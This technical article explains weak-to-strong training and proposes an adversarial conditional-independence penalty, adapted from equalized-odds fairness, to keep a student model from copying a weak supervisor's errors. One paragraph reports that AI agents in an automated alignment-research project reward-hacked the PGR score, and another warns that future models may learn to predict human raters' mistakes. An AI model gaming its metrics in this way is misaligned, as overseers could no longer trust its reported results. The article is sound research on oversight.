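# Adversarial penalties that make a student model independent of its weak supervisor given the true answer

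## Weak supervision, copied errors and the fairness method borrowed to prevent them

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns a task from the labels of a weak supervisor, which is a less capable model or sometimes a person. Researchers study this setup mainly as a stand-in for a problem they expect with future AI systems, which people will have to train on tasks they cannot judge reliably. The supervisor's labels are sometimes wrong, and a student that fits them closely will reproduce some of the mistakes.

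One proposed remedy comes from algorithmic fairness, the study of automated decisions that treat groups of people differently. Some fairness researchers train a predictor against a second model, the adversary, that learns to recover a person's race or sex from the predictions. In the weak-to-strong version, the adversary learns to predict the supervisor's label from the student's answer and the true answer. Training penalizes the student to the extent that its answer improves this prediction beyond what the true answer alone allows. Because the adversary needs true answers, this part of the training can use only the small set of inputs whose true answers are known.

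### Training on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the setup its standard form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first fine-tuned a small pretrained language model, the weak supervisor, on true labels and collected its predictions on fresh examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those predictions. They also fine-tuned the larger model separately on true labels, and took the resulting accuracy as the ceiling for what the student could achieve with a perfect supervisor.

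X is an input, W is the weak label the supervisor gives it, Y is the gold label (the true answer), and S is the student's output, either an answer or a probability. In the proposed method, every training input has a W, but only a small gold subset also has a Y.

Burns and colleagues score the result by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

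Suppose that, on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor answers 700 correctly, the larger model trained on gold labels answers 900, and the student trained on weak labels answers 800. The student has closed 100 of the 200-question gap between the other two, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the model trained on gold labels.

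The experiments covered 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer). Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks, while the usual recovery on reward modeling was about a tenth. A modified training objective, the confidence loss, rewards the student for making confident predictions even where they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it had little effect or did some harm when the two models were close in size.

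These results are from 2023, and at least one later project has reached a much higher score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, two human researchers spent seven days on a small pair of Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents on the same problem reached 0.97 after five more days. In a technical post on that work, Anthropic says the agents also reward-hacked, raising the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain then vanished in production. A PGR near 1 on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that students in general have stopped copying their supervisors' errors.

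### Measuring imitation

PGR does not distinguish mistakes the student copied from mistakes it made on its own. To measure copying, Burns and colleagues used student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. If they agree on 780 of the 1,000 questions in the example above, at least 80 of those agreements must be shared mistakes, because the supervisor is right on only 700. In the actual experiments, agreement after plain fine-tuning on weak labels was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, across all three kinds of task and all model sizes.

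Splitting agreement by whether the supervisor was right gives a sharper picture. The example could divide like this:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (700 questions) | 640 | 60 |
| Supervisor wrong (300 questions) | 160 | 140 |

Because each question has only two possible answers, the student and its supervisor gave the same wrong answer on all 140 questions in the bottom right corner. The student is right on 91% of the questions its supervisor gets right and 53% of those its supervisor gets wrong. Some of the 140 are probably hard questions that the larger student model would have missed with any labels, so 140 is an upper limit on the number of copied errors.

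When Burns and colleagues made this split on the language tasks, they were surprised to find that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. A larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, including wrong ones, and nothing in the training discouraged it from doing so. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They also found that the confidence loss lowered agreement mostly on the questions that the supervisor got wrong.

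Burns and colleagues also found signs of imitation when they studied early stopping. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once, because it learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes afterward. They then measured the effect of stopping at the best moment, as judged by true test labels. On language tasks, this made PGR about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they used weak labels to choose the stopping point. On reward modeling, the gain was around 5 points. They call this cheating, since it uses labels that the method should not have, and offer it only as an estimate of how much imitation lowers performance. With the confidence loss, the gain on language tasks shrank to roughly 5 points, which fits the idea that there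 was less imitation left to avoid.

Burns and colleagues warn against extending the finding about larger students to human supervisors. Their students were not pretrained to predict the outputs of small language models, but future models will have had a lot of practice predicting what people think and say, because human writing makes up so much of their training data. Predicting the human rater's answer may be easy for such a model, perhaps easier than the task itself, and training on the weak labels rewards both solutions.

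### Which errors a student inherits

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 explains part of this behavior. Most of it treats the student as a linear model on fixed features, a common approximation to fine-tuning. In several of these analyses, the student copies the supervisor errors that its own features can express and filters out much of the rest.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simple example. The true answer is a number y, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The supervisor's only useful feature is a mixture of y and unrelated noise z, with 60% of the variance coming from y. Its best prediction is then about 0.6y + 0.49z, which has a mean squared error of 0.4. The student's features contain y itself but not z. It learns the 0.6y part of the supervisor's labels because that part depends only on y. It can memorize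 the z part on the training inputs, but has no feature that would let it predict z on new ones. On new inputs, the student therefore avoids the supervisor's noise but still shrinks y by the same factor, so its error is about 0.4y, with a mean square of 0.16.

Xue and colleagues used the same theory to derive a measure of how far the supervisor's blind spots overlap with what the student can express. The measure can be computed without true labels, and it correlated strongly with the student's error in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar division for students trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training through many small updates. The supervisor's error carries over in full in the directions the student learns and shrinks in the others, and whatever the supervisor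 cannot represent limits how good the student can become.

Filtering is only one source of improvement. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can also compensate for its supervisor's overfitting, and can learn a task's easy features from the supervisor while drawing the hard ones from its own pretraining.

The size of a supervisor's error does not reliably predict whether the student will inherit it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a large error can disappear in the student when the student's features cannot express it, while a small one can be passed on in full. The paper also constructs two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students but different true answers. The student improves on its supervisor in one world and does worse than it in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish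 the two worlds, but true labels can, and the number of labels required depends on how many directions remain uncertain rather than on the size of the student's representation. This is a reason to collect a gold subset that does not depend on fairness research.

Training time and the number of weak labels also affect how much the student copies its supervisor's errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze a simplified, infinitely wide student network. If trained to the end, the student reproduces the supervisor. If training stops at the right time, then for suitable targets the student's error falls to the order of the square of the supervisor's error, and no stopping time can do better than the square. On a scale where 1 is the error of always predicting zero, a supervisor error of 0.01 would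 become roughly 0.0001. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a comparable effect without early stopping. In their main linear model, too few weak labels give the student too little signal, and too many let it absorb the supervisor's noise.

Mistakes that follow a pattern in the inputs are harder for the student to avoid. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider supervisors that rely on a misleading cue, such as a pasture in the background when telling cows from camels. If a rare group, such as cows in deserts, makes up a different share of the supervisor's training data than of the student's, the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. The gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the two shares grows.

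This work suggests that the copied errors worth penalizing are the supervisor's regular ones that the student can also represent. A well-equipped student will often lose the random part of the supervisor's error without a penalty. A student that predicts what the human rater would answer would make regular errors of this kind. The proofs mostly concern regression with squared error, so they support this as a tendency and give no figures for a language model answering yes-or-no questions.

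### Two fairness criteria and a loan

In fairness research, a protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that should not improperly affect a decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compared two ways to express this idea mathematically, using lending as one example.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 would. Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the group, so the bank must approve the same percentage of each. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 50, which breaks the rule. To comply at 65 approvals per group, it would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and lend to 15 in group B who would default. Hardt and colleagues also object that a bank could choose applicants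 carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still comply as long as the percentages matched. They note that this can happen without ill intent when the bank has little data on one group.

Equalized odds is the criterion they proposed instead. It requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision this comes down to two equations:

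P(approve | group A, would repay) = P(approve | group B, would repay)

P(approve | group A, would default) = P(approve | group B, would default)

A bank that approves 90% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group satisfies equalized odds. It approves 76 people in group A (72 repayers and 4 defaulters) and 55 in group B (45 and 10). The criterion permits these totals to differ because the groups differ in repayment. A perfect predictor always passes, since it approves 100% of repayers and 0% of defaulters in both groups. A bank that approves everybody also passes, so equalized odds has to be combined with some pressure toward accuracy.

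Checking equalized odds requires each person's prediction, group and true outcome. Hardt and colleagues assume all three are available and enforce the criterion by adjusting a predictor after it has been trained. Adversarial training instead builds the criterion into training.

### The weak label in place of the protected attribute

Carrying the criterion over to weak-to-strong training means replacing the parts one by one.

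| Lending | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|
| Applicant's file | Input X |
| Repayment or default | Gold label Y |
| Bank's prediction | Student output S |
| Protected attribute | Weak label W |
| Demographic parity | S independent of W (marginal penalty) |
| Equalized odds | S independent of W given Y (conditional penalty) |

Like demographic parity, the marginal penalty would push a perfect student away from correct answers. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, its labels W correlate with the truth and therefore with a perfect student's answers S. An adversary that sees only those answers could guess W correctly 70% of the time, so the student would incur a penalty for being right. Under the conditional penalty, the adversary already has the true answer Y, so a perfect student's answers give it no further information about W.

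The conditional penalty is meant to make the student say yes equally often whether the supervisor said yes or no, among questions with the same true answer. The student in the earlier table is far from this, since it answered 91% of questions correctly where the supervisor was right and 53% where the supervisor was wrong.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because a weak-to-strong student trains directly on W, while a bank does not train its model to predict an applicant's group. The main objective trains S to match W on every input, and the penalty discourages it from matching the part of W that Y does not explain. Burns and colleagues came close to the same analogy in 2023. They listed adversarial training among the methods for removing known biases, and described their own problem as an especially difficult case because the bias is unknown. Comparing W with Y on a gold subset reveals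 the bias on those inputs.

Fairness researchers usually have outcomes but often lack the protected attribute, which is the reverse of the situation in weak supervision. Liu and colleagues note that group annotations can be costly or even infeasible to obtain, and *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that sensitive attributes remain difficult to access in practice. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a "demographic-scarce" regime in which only some examples include the attribute. Methods for that regime typically fill in the missing attributes. One trains a separate classifier to guess each person's group, keeps the high-confidence guesses, and assigns random groups to everyone else.

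In weak-to-strong training, W is available for every input because the supervisor labeled them all, but Y is scarce. Filling in the missing values of Y would mean guessing the true answer, which is what the student is supposed to learn. Outside the gold subset, S and W are enough to compute the marginal penalty, but the correct penalty is the conditional one, which also needs Y. Y may also be very scarce in the cases that motivate the research, since Burns and colleagues point out that there will be no ground truth for tasks that people cannot evaluate. A gold subset requires that someone can establish the answers for at least some inputs, perhaps slowly or at great expense.

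### Existing tests

As of December 2026, literature searches have found no experiment that trains a student with this conditional penalty against a weak supervisor's labels. Evidence for or against the penalty has to come from research on fairness and noisy labels, and from weak-to-strong experiments with other methods.

The closest published method is *KnowMAN* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2021), a system for text classification. Its weak labels come from hand-written rules, such as a keyword that marks a comment as spam, and a model trained on such labels tends to learn the keywords and little else. *KnowMAN* adds an adversary that predicts which rule labeled the input from the model's internal features. Training then adjusts the features to make that prediction harder while keeping them useful for predicting the weak label.

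This helped on most of their tests. With simple word-frequency inputs, adding the adversary raised accuracy from 0.91 to 0.94 on spam comments and from 0.75 to 0.77 on film reviews. On a task of finding married couples in news text, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.21 to 0.35. With a pretrained language model as the encoder, the system reached 0.90 on spam, slightly below the 0.92 of ordinary fine-tuning, though März and colleagues consider that dataset too small to show significant differences.

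Their adversary never sees a true label, so the system resembles the marginal penalty more than the conditional one and shares the marginal penalty's weakness. A keyword rule for spam always labels a message as spam when it matches, so features that hid the rule completely would also hide much of the answer. März and colleagues limit this effect by weighting the adversary's influence, and found that the best weight varied between datasets.

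## What it means for a student to be independent of its supervisor given the truth

The conditional penalty aims at a single statistical condition. Among inputs that share a true answer, the student should make mistakes equally often whether the supervisor was right or wrong. On a yes-or-no task, this gives one equation for each true answer:

P(S wrong | W right, Y = yes) = P(S wrong | W wrong, Y = yes)

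P(S wrong | W right, Y = no) = P(S wrong | W wrong, Y = no)

These are the equalized-odds equations from the lending example, with weak labels in place of groups. The student's error rate can still differ between the two classes. A student that gets 5% of the true yeses and 20% of the true noes wrong satisfies the condition, as long as each rate is the same whether the supervisor is right or wrong.

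The condition also allows the student to repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a student gets 12% of questions wrong regardless of what the supervisor does, it will also get about 12% of the questions the supervisor missed wrong. It violates the condition only if its error rate on those questions is higher or lower than on the rest.

When S is a probability, its whole distribution has to match. Suppose a student is right equally often whether the supervisor was right or wrong, but is 95% confident where the supervisor was right and 70% confident where it was wrong. Its answers satisfy the condition even though its probabilities do not. The reverse cannot happen because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, if a score satisfies equalized odds, so does any decision that depends on the score alone.

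### The condition as a quantity of information

Information theory combines the two equations into one number. The entropy of a variable, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 80% has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The conditional mutual information of S and W given Y is the uncertainty about the weak label for someone who knows Y, minus the uncertainty for someone who knows both Y and S:

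I(S;W|Y) = H(W|Y) − H(W|S,Y)

In terms of probabilities, this is

I(S;W|Y) = Σ P(s,w,y) log₂ [ P(s,w|y) / (P(s|y) P(w|y)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of values of the three variables. If S and W are independent within each true class, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. Any dependence makes the total positive. The condition is therefore I(S;W|Y) = 0.

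Fairness researchers use the same equation to define equalized odds. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) uses this definition and then studies designs that permit a small, bounded correlation.

The number of bits also measures how much the student's output S helps an adversary predict W. A theorem in *FR-Train* (2020), a fairness method, implies that I(S;W|Y) is exactly how much the best possible adversary reduces its log loss (average surprise, in bits) by seeing S as well as Y. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) proves that if even the best adversary cannot get its loss below H(W|Y), the lowest loss possible from Y alone, the prediction satisfies equalized odds.

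### Two students with the same accuracy

In an example with 1,000 inputs, the true answer is yes for 500 and no for 500. The supervisor labels 400 inputs in each class correctly and 100 wrongly, so its accuracy is 80%. The 100 wrongly labeled inputs in each class form that class's supervisor-error cell.

Two students each answer 880 of the 1,000 inputs correctly. The independent student is right 88% of the time whether or not the supervisor is. The correlated student is right on 97% of the inputs the supervisor got right and 52% of those it got wrong. These rates are the same in each class.

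| | Supervisor right (800 inputs) | Supervisor wrong (200 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent student right | 704 | 176 |
| Independent student wrong | 96 | 24 |
| Correlated student right | 776 | 104 |
| Correlated student wrong | 24 | 96 |

Each student makes 120 mistakes. The independent student shares 24 of them with the supervisor, and the correlated student shares 96. The independent student therefore agrees with the supervisor on 728 inputs (72.8%) and the correlated student on 872 (87.2%), counting the inputs where both models are right and those where both are wrong.

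An agreement rate of 72.8% may look like imitation, but it is what two unrelated models with these accuracies would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, warn about this when they measure how similar language models are. The overlap to expect by chance is

0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728

They built on an index that divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The index is 0 for the independent student and (0.872 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.53, for the correlated one. They refined it to use the models' probabilities and applied it to 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students. Students gained more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors.

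The index is only an approximate test of the condition, because it pools the true classes. Suppose the supervisor were right on 95% of the yeses and 65% of the noes, and the student on 98% and 78%, with their errors independent within each class. The condition would hold, and the overall accuracies would again be 80% and 88%. But the two models would agree on 75.8% of inputs, giving an index of 0.11, because both are less accurate on the noes.

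Conditional mutual information avoids this problem. In the original example, the uncertainty about the weak label given only the true answer is 0.722 bits. The independent student's output does not reduce this, but the correlated student's output does, mostly through its mistakes. When the correlated student is wrong, the supervisor is also wrong in 96 of 120 cases. When it is right, the supervisor is also right in 776 of 880 cases. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.548 bits, so the student's output reveals about 0.17 bits, roughly a quarter of the initial uncertainty. The adversary's accuracy rises from 80% to 87.2%.

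### Why the adversary needs the true answer

Zhang and colleagues give their adversary only the prediction for demographic parity, and both the prediction and the true label for equalized odds. This choice strongly affects which students the penalty favors. The next table shows how much information about W an ideal adversary would extract from four students, with and without access to Y.

| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with supervisor | Leak without Y (bits) | Leak with Y (bits) |
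|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% | 0.28 | 0 |
| Independent | 88% | 72.8% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlated | 88% | 87.2% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Exact copy of supervisor | 80% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 |

As with the 70% supervisor earlier, a perfect student incurs a marginal penalty for being right, in this case 0.28 bits. The independent student's penalty is only 0.16 bits, so a perfect student could lower its penalty by introducing random mistakes. The conditional penalty is zero for both of these students but positive for the correlated student and the copy.

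Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use causal reasoning to choose between marginal and conditional independence. They want a predictor whose output would stay the same if some irrelevant property Z of the input changed. In one of their examples, changing a film's genre should not change the star rating that a model predicts from the text of a review. Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so they work out what pattern such a predictor would produce in observed data.

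The right independence criterion depends on whether the truth, Y, causes the input or the input causes Y. When Y causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the text of the review, the prediction should be independent of Z given Y. When the input causes Y, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful, the criterion also depends on why Z and Y are linked. If they share a common cause, the prediction should be independent of Z without conditioning on Y. If the link arises only from how the data were selected, and Z has no real bearing on Y, the prediction should again be independent of Z given Y.

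The common-cause case is the least intuitive. Suppose that people who buy books write more positive reviews than people who buy shoes, and are also more generous with helpful votes. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, a shoe review probably needed better writing than a book review did. A model that scores only the quality of the writing will then tend to score shoe reviews higher than book reviews with the same votes. Because the shoe reviews are also more negative, the model's scores will be correlated with sentiment, and a conditional penalty would punish the model even though it ignores sentiment.

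Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on text classifiers, measuring the distance between distributions directly instead of training an adversary. One test used clothing reviews, where the rating shapes the text, and they planted a meaningless cue in common words such as "the". Changing the cue altered 1.4% of predictions after training with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. On another task of this kind, with real reviews and sentiment as the irrelevant property, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

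Weak labels fit this framework imperfectly because Z influences the input in the theory, whereas a supervisor computes W from the input. W fits best as a stand-in for whatever cue misleads the supervisor. Veitch and colleagues similarly treat the presence of negation words in a sentence as a stand-in for the writer's intention to negate.

On this reading, their theorem supports the conditional penalty for tasks in which the truth shapes the input, such as judging a reviewer's opinion. It supports the penalty less strongly for tasks in which the answer follows from the question, such as mathematics, and they write that the extension to question answering is not obvious. A marginal penalty on W would not solve the problem in those tasks, because it would still penalize correct answers.

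### Useless students that also pass

A student that says yes to everything is independent of its supervisor given the true answer, and so is one that flips a coin for each answer. A student that always gives the opposite of the true answer also satisfies the condition, since its error rate is 100% whether the supervisor was right or wrong. The conditional penalty gives all three the same score as a perfect student.

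Training can produce a model that meets the independence condition only because it gives the same answer for every input. This happened when Veitch and colleagues set their conditional penalty too high on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another.

The separate term that rewards accuracy could use true labels, but only the gold subset has them. The ordinary objective of matching the weak labels can also do the job, provided that the condition holds. In the two-class example, any student that satisfies the condition has

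agreement with supervisor = 0.2 + 0.6 × accuracy

A perfect student agrees with the supervisor on 80% of inputs, the independent student on 72.8%, a coin flipper on 50% and an inverted student on 20%. Among students that pass the independence test, the one that best matches the weak labels is also the most accurate.

The correlated student agrees with the weak labels on 87.2% of examples and an exact copy of the supervisor on 100%, so training on the weak labels without the penalty would favor both over a perfect student. The two terms of the loss correct each other's weaknesses, but they also conflict throughout training. A student can match the weak labels better by slightly violating the independence condition, and the penalty's weight determines how much that violation adds to the loss.

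The formula also implies that on a yes-or-no task where the supervisor beats chance in both classes, a student that satisfies the condition cannot agree with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy after plain fine-tuning. Those students violated the condition, though some of the excess agreement may come from questions that are hard for both models.

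### How independence turns supervisor errors into random noise

A stronger version of the condition applies to the student's internal representation R, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. If R is independent of W given Y, then S is too, because the student computes S from R alone. *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures* (2022) uses this fact to secure equalized odds. The reverse does not hold, because a student's answers can satisfy the condition while its representation still contains everything needed to reconstruct the supervisor's mistakes.

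*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) gives a related guarantee for an adversary that receives both a representation and the true label. The best adversary's objective value is an upper bound on how far any classifier built on that representation can depart from equalized odds.

The benefit of having the condition hold for R follows from a short calculation. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let a be the share of true noes that the supervisor labels yes, and b the share of true yeses that it labels yes. By the rules of probability,

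P(W=1|R) = P(W=1|Y=0,R) × P(Y=0|R) + P(W=1|Y=1,R) × P(Y=1|R)

If R tells us nothing about W beyond what Y does, the first factor in each product is just a or b:

P(W=1|R) = a + (b − a) × P(Y=1|R)

The weak labels now look like the true labels with some flipped at random, each no becoming yes with probability a and each yes becoming no with probability 1 − b. Researchers call this class-dependent noise. The supervisor's errors may still follow a regular pattern in the inputs, but nothing in R reveals it.

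In the example, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. The supervisor labels an input yes with probability 0.74 if the input has a 90% chance of being a true yes, and with probability 0.26 if it has a 10% chance. A model that uses R to predict the weak label will therefore rank inputs in the correct order, and a cutoff at 0.5 will give the same answers as the same cutoff on the true probabilities.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that two measures of performance keep the same best solution under this kind of noise as on true labels: the average of the error rates in the two classes, and the probability that a random yes example scores higher than a random no example.

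For the best ordinary accuracy, the cutoff should be (a + b)/2, which is 0.5 only when the supervisor is equally reliable in both classes. If the supervisor labels 90% of true yeses as yes (a = 0.9) and 40% of true noes as yes (b = 0.4), the right cutoff is 0.65. A student that kept the cutoff at 0.5 would label as yes any input with more than a 20% chance of being a yes. The gold subset can supply estimates of a and b.

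Noise also slows learning. Menon and colleagues' bounds on the remaining error grow as a and b get closer, by a factor of about 1.7 in the example. If a equals b, the weak labels contain no information about the truth, and if b is smaller than a, they are negatively correlated with it.

The same reasoning explains the regression example of Xue and colleagues, in which the student's features contained the true value y but not the noise z in the supervisor's labels. Pretraining had therefore made the student independent of the supervisor given y, without any penalty. The student learned 0.6y, where the factor 0.6 corresponds to b − a. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor adds error in regression, but in a balanced yes-or-no task like the one above, it only moves probabilities toward 0.5 and changes no answers.

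Li and Cai show with a numerical example how much this separation can matter. They compare two settings in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one setting and 6 in the other, only because in the first the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. When R satisfies the condition, everything in W beyond the a-and-b formula is uncorrelated with every function of R, so a student that minimizes squared error over R filters it out.

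### The same assumption in co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used this argument long before anyone trained strong models on labels from weak ones. They wanted to classify web pages with very few labels. Each page had two views: the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. Co-training builds one classifier for each view, and each classifier labels new examples for the other.

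Their analysis assumes that the two views are independent given the page's true category. A crude classifier that reads only one view then provides labels with class-dependent noise to a learner that reads only the other. They prove that the learner can reach any desired accuracy from unlabeled pages, as long as the crude classifier is somewhat informative and the task is learnable under ordinary random noise. In the notation above, the crude classifier is the supervisor, and it is informative when b is greater than a. Menon and colleagues credit this work with an early special case of their own result.

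Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on the task of finding course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four university computer science departments, starting with 12 labeled pages. Ordinary training on those 12 pages, using both views, gave an error rate of 11.1%, and co-training reduced it to 5.0%. Always answering no would have given an error rate of 22%. These results are averages over five random splits of one small dataset, and they do not show that the views were independent.

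Blum and Mitchell note that, under the independence assumption, only four labelings are consistent with the unlabeled data: the true one, its exact opposite, all yes and all no. A slight initial bias toward the truth is enough to pick the right one. They see this as a reason to doubt the assumption, since it would make unlabeled data implausibly powerful. Later work treats independence as a matter of degree. According to *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025), the closer two views are to independence given the label, the more their agreement reflects the truth rather than shared errors.

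There is some reason to expect independence in co-training, because different people usually write a page and the links to it, but a weak supervisor and its student read the same input. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model's errors are deterministic, so it gets the same inputs wrong every time. Someone who knew the full input could therefore run the supervisor and learn W exactly. The full input can be independent of W given Y only if the supervisor gives the same label to all inputs of the same class, and a supervisor with some errors in each class does not.

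Class-dependent noise can therefore describe the supervisor's mistakes only if the representation R omits whatever would predict them. The penalty has to remove that information from R during training, even though some of it may also help predict the true answer. For example, if the supervisor fails on long questions, R may have to discard question length even where length helps predict the answer.

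## How the student and the adversary are trained

Training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the student. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs with weak labels and run the student on them. Compute the weak-label loss, which is the student's average log loss in predicting W.
2. Draw another batch from the gold subset and run the student on it.
3. Give the adversary the student's outputs S and the gold labels Y from the gold batch. The adversary returns a probability for each possible weak label, and its loss is the average log loss of those probabilities against the actual W.
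4. Change the adversary's weights to lower its loss, keeping the student fixed. Repeat this a few times if the adversary learns slowly.
5. Compute the adversary's loss again. Keeping the adversary fixed, change the student's weights to lower the total:

weak-label loss − λ × adversary's loss

The minus sign rewards the student when the adversary predicts badly, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the reward. S must be the student's probability because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a rounded yes or no would block the gradient to the student. The adversary is no longer needed after the last round. *On the Fairness Road* (Grari, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) presents a weighted total of this kind as the relaxed form of a stricter problem, in which even the best adversary's loss must stay above a fixed threshold.

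Using two separate batches has a precedent in fairness research. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) had labels for both protected attributes on only 28% of the examples in one dataset. They trained the classifier on all the examples and the adversary on the annotated ones, which somewhat worsened the balance between accuracy and fairness.

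### Two ways to update the student

The simplest implementation puts a gradient reversal layer between the student and the adversary. The layer leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the student. A single step of ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss and the student's weights to raise it.

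*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced this layer to hide which of two datasets an example came from. In a later version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the adversary's loss, so a small λ also slows the adversary's learning. In the 2014 version, the adversary trains at full speed even while λ is zero. That suits a warm-up period like the one in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), which held the coefficient at zero for the first five passes through the data.

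Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate update. Let g be the gradient of the main loss with respect to the student's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The student's weights move in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − αh

where α plays the part of λ, and proj_h g, the projection term, is the part of g that lies along h.

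Suppose the student has only two weights, with g = (2, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection term, the formula gives (1.5, 2), so the weights move by (−1.5, −2) times the learning rate. This step goes against h, so it lowers the adversary's loss despite the penalty. The projection term subtracts (2, 0), so the formula gives (−0.5, 2) and the weights move by (0.5, −2) times the learning rate. The adversary's loss now rises, and the main loss still falls, though less than half as fast as without the projection term.

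The projection would probably matter more in weak-to-strong training than in fairness, because the student's main loss trains it to match W, the same label that the adversary predicts. A step that lowers the main loss will therefore often help the adversary too.

Adversarial training can do more than delete an input, as a synthetic test by Zhang and colleagues shows. Their predictor received a protected attribute r and a noisy measurement u. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of about 0.7. Removing r would not have helped, because u also depended on r. With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, the predictor learned weights of 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r, which cancels r's effect on u. A weak-to-strong student does not receive W as an input, but in principle it could estimate the supervisor's label from the question and subtract that estimate in the same way.

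### What the adversary's loss measures

The adversary's loss gives an estimate of I(S;W|Y), the information that S leaks about W beyond what Y reveals. If the adversary's probabilities were exactly right, its loss would be H(W|S,Y). Any inaccuracy adds to the loss:

adversary's loss = H(W|S,Y) + D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is never negative. Subtracting both sides from H(W|Y) gives

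H(W|Y) − adversary's loss = I(S;W|Y) − D ≤ I(S;W|Y)

The left side is therefore a lower bound on the information the student leaks. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) proves the conditional identity behind this bound, and *SoFaiR* (2022) gives the same derivation for an adversary that is not given the true label. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces the bound to Barber and Agakov (2003).

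The correlated student from the earlier example is right on 97% of the inputs its supervisor gets right and 52% of those it gets wrong. H(W|Y) is 0.722 bits and the best adversary's loss is 0.548, so the leak is the difference, 0.174 bits. This adversary gives the supervisor an 88% chance of being right when the student is right, and 20% when the student is wrong. A less well-trained adversary might give 90% and 40%. Its loss would be 0.566 bits, and the estimated leak would be 0.156. An untrained adversary that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit, which gives an estimate of −0.28. An amount of information can't be negative, but the estimate is still a valid lower bound on the leak.

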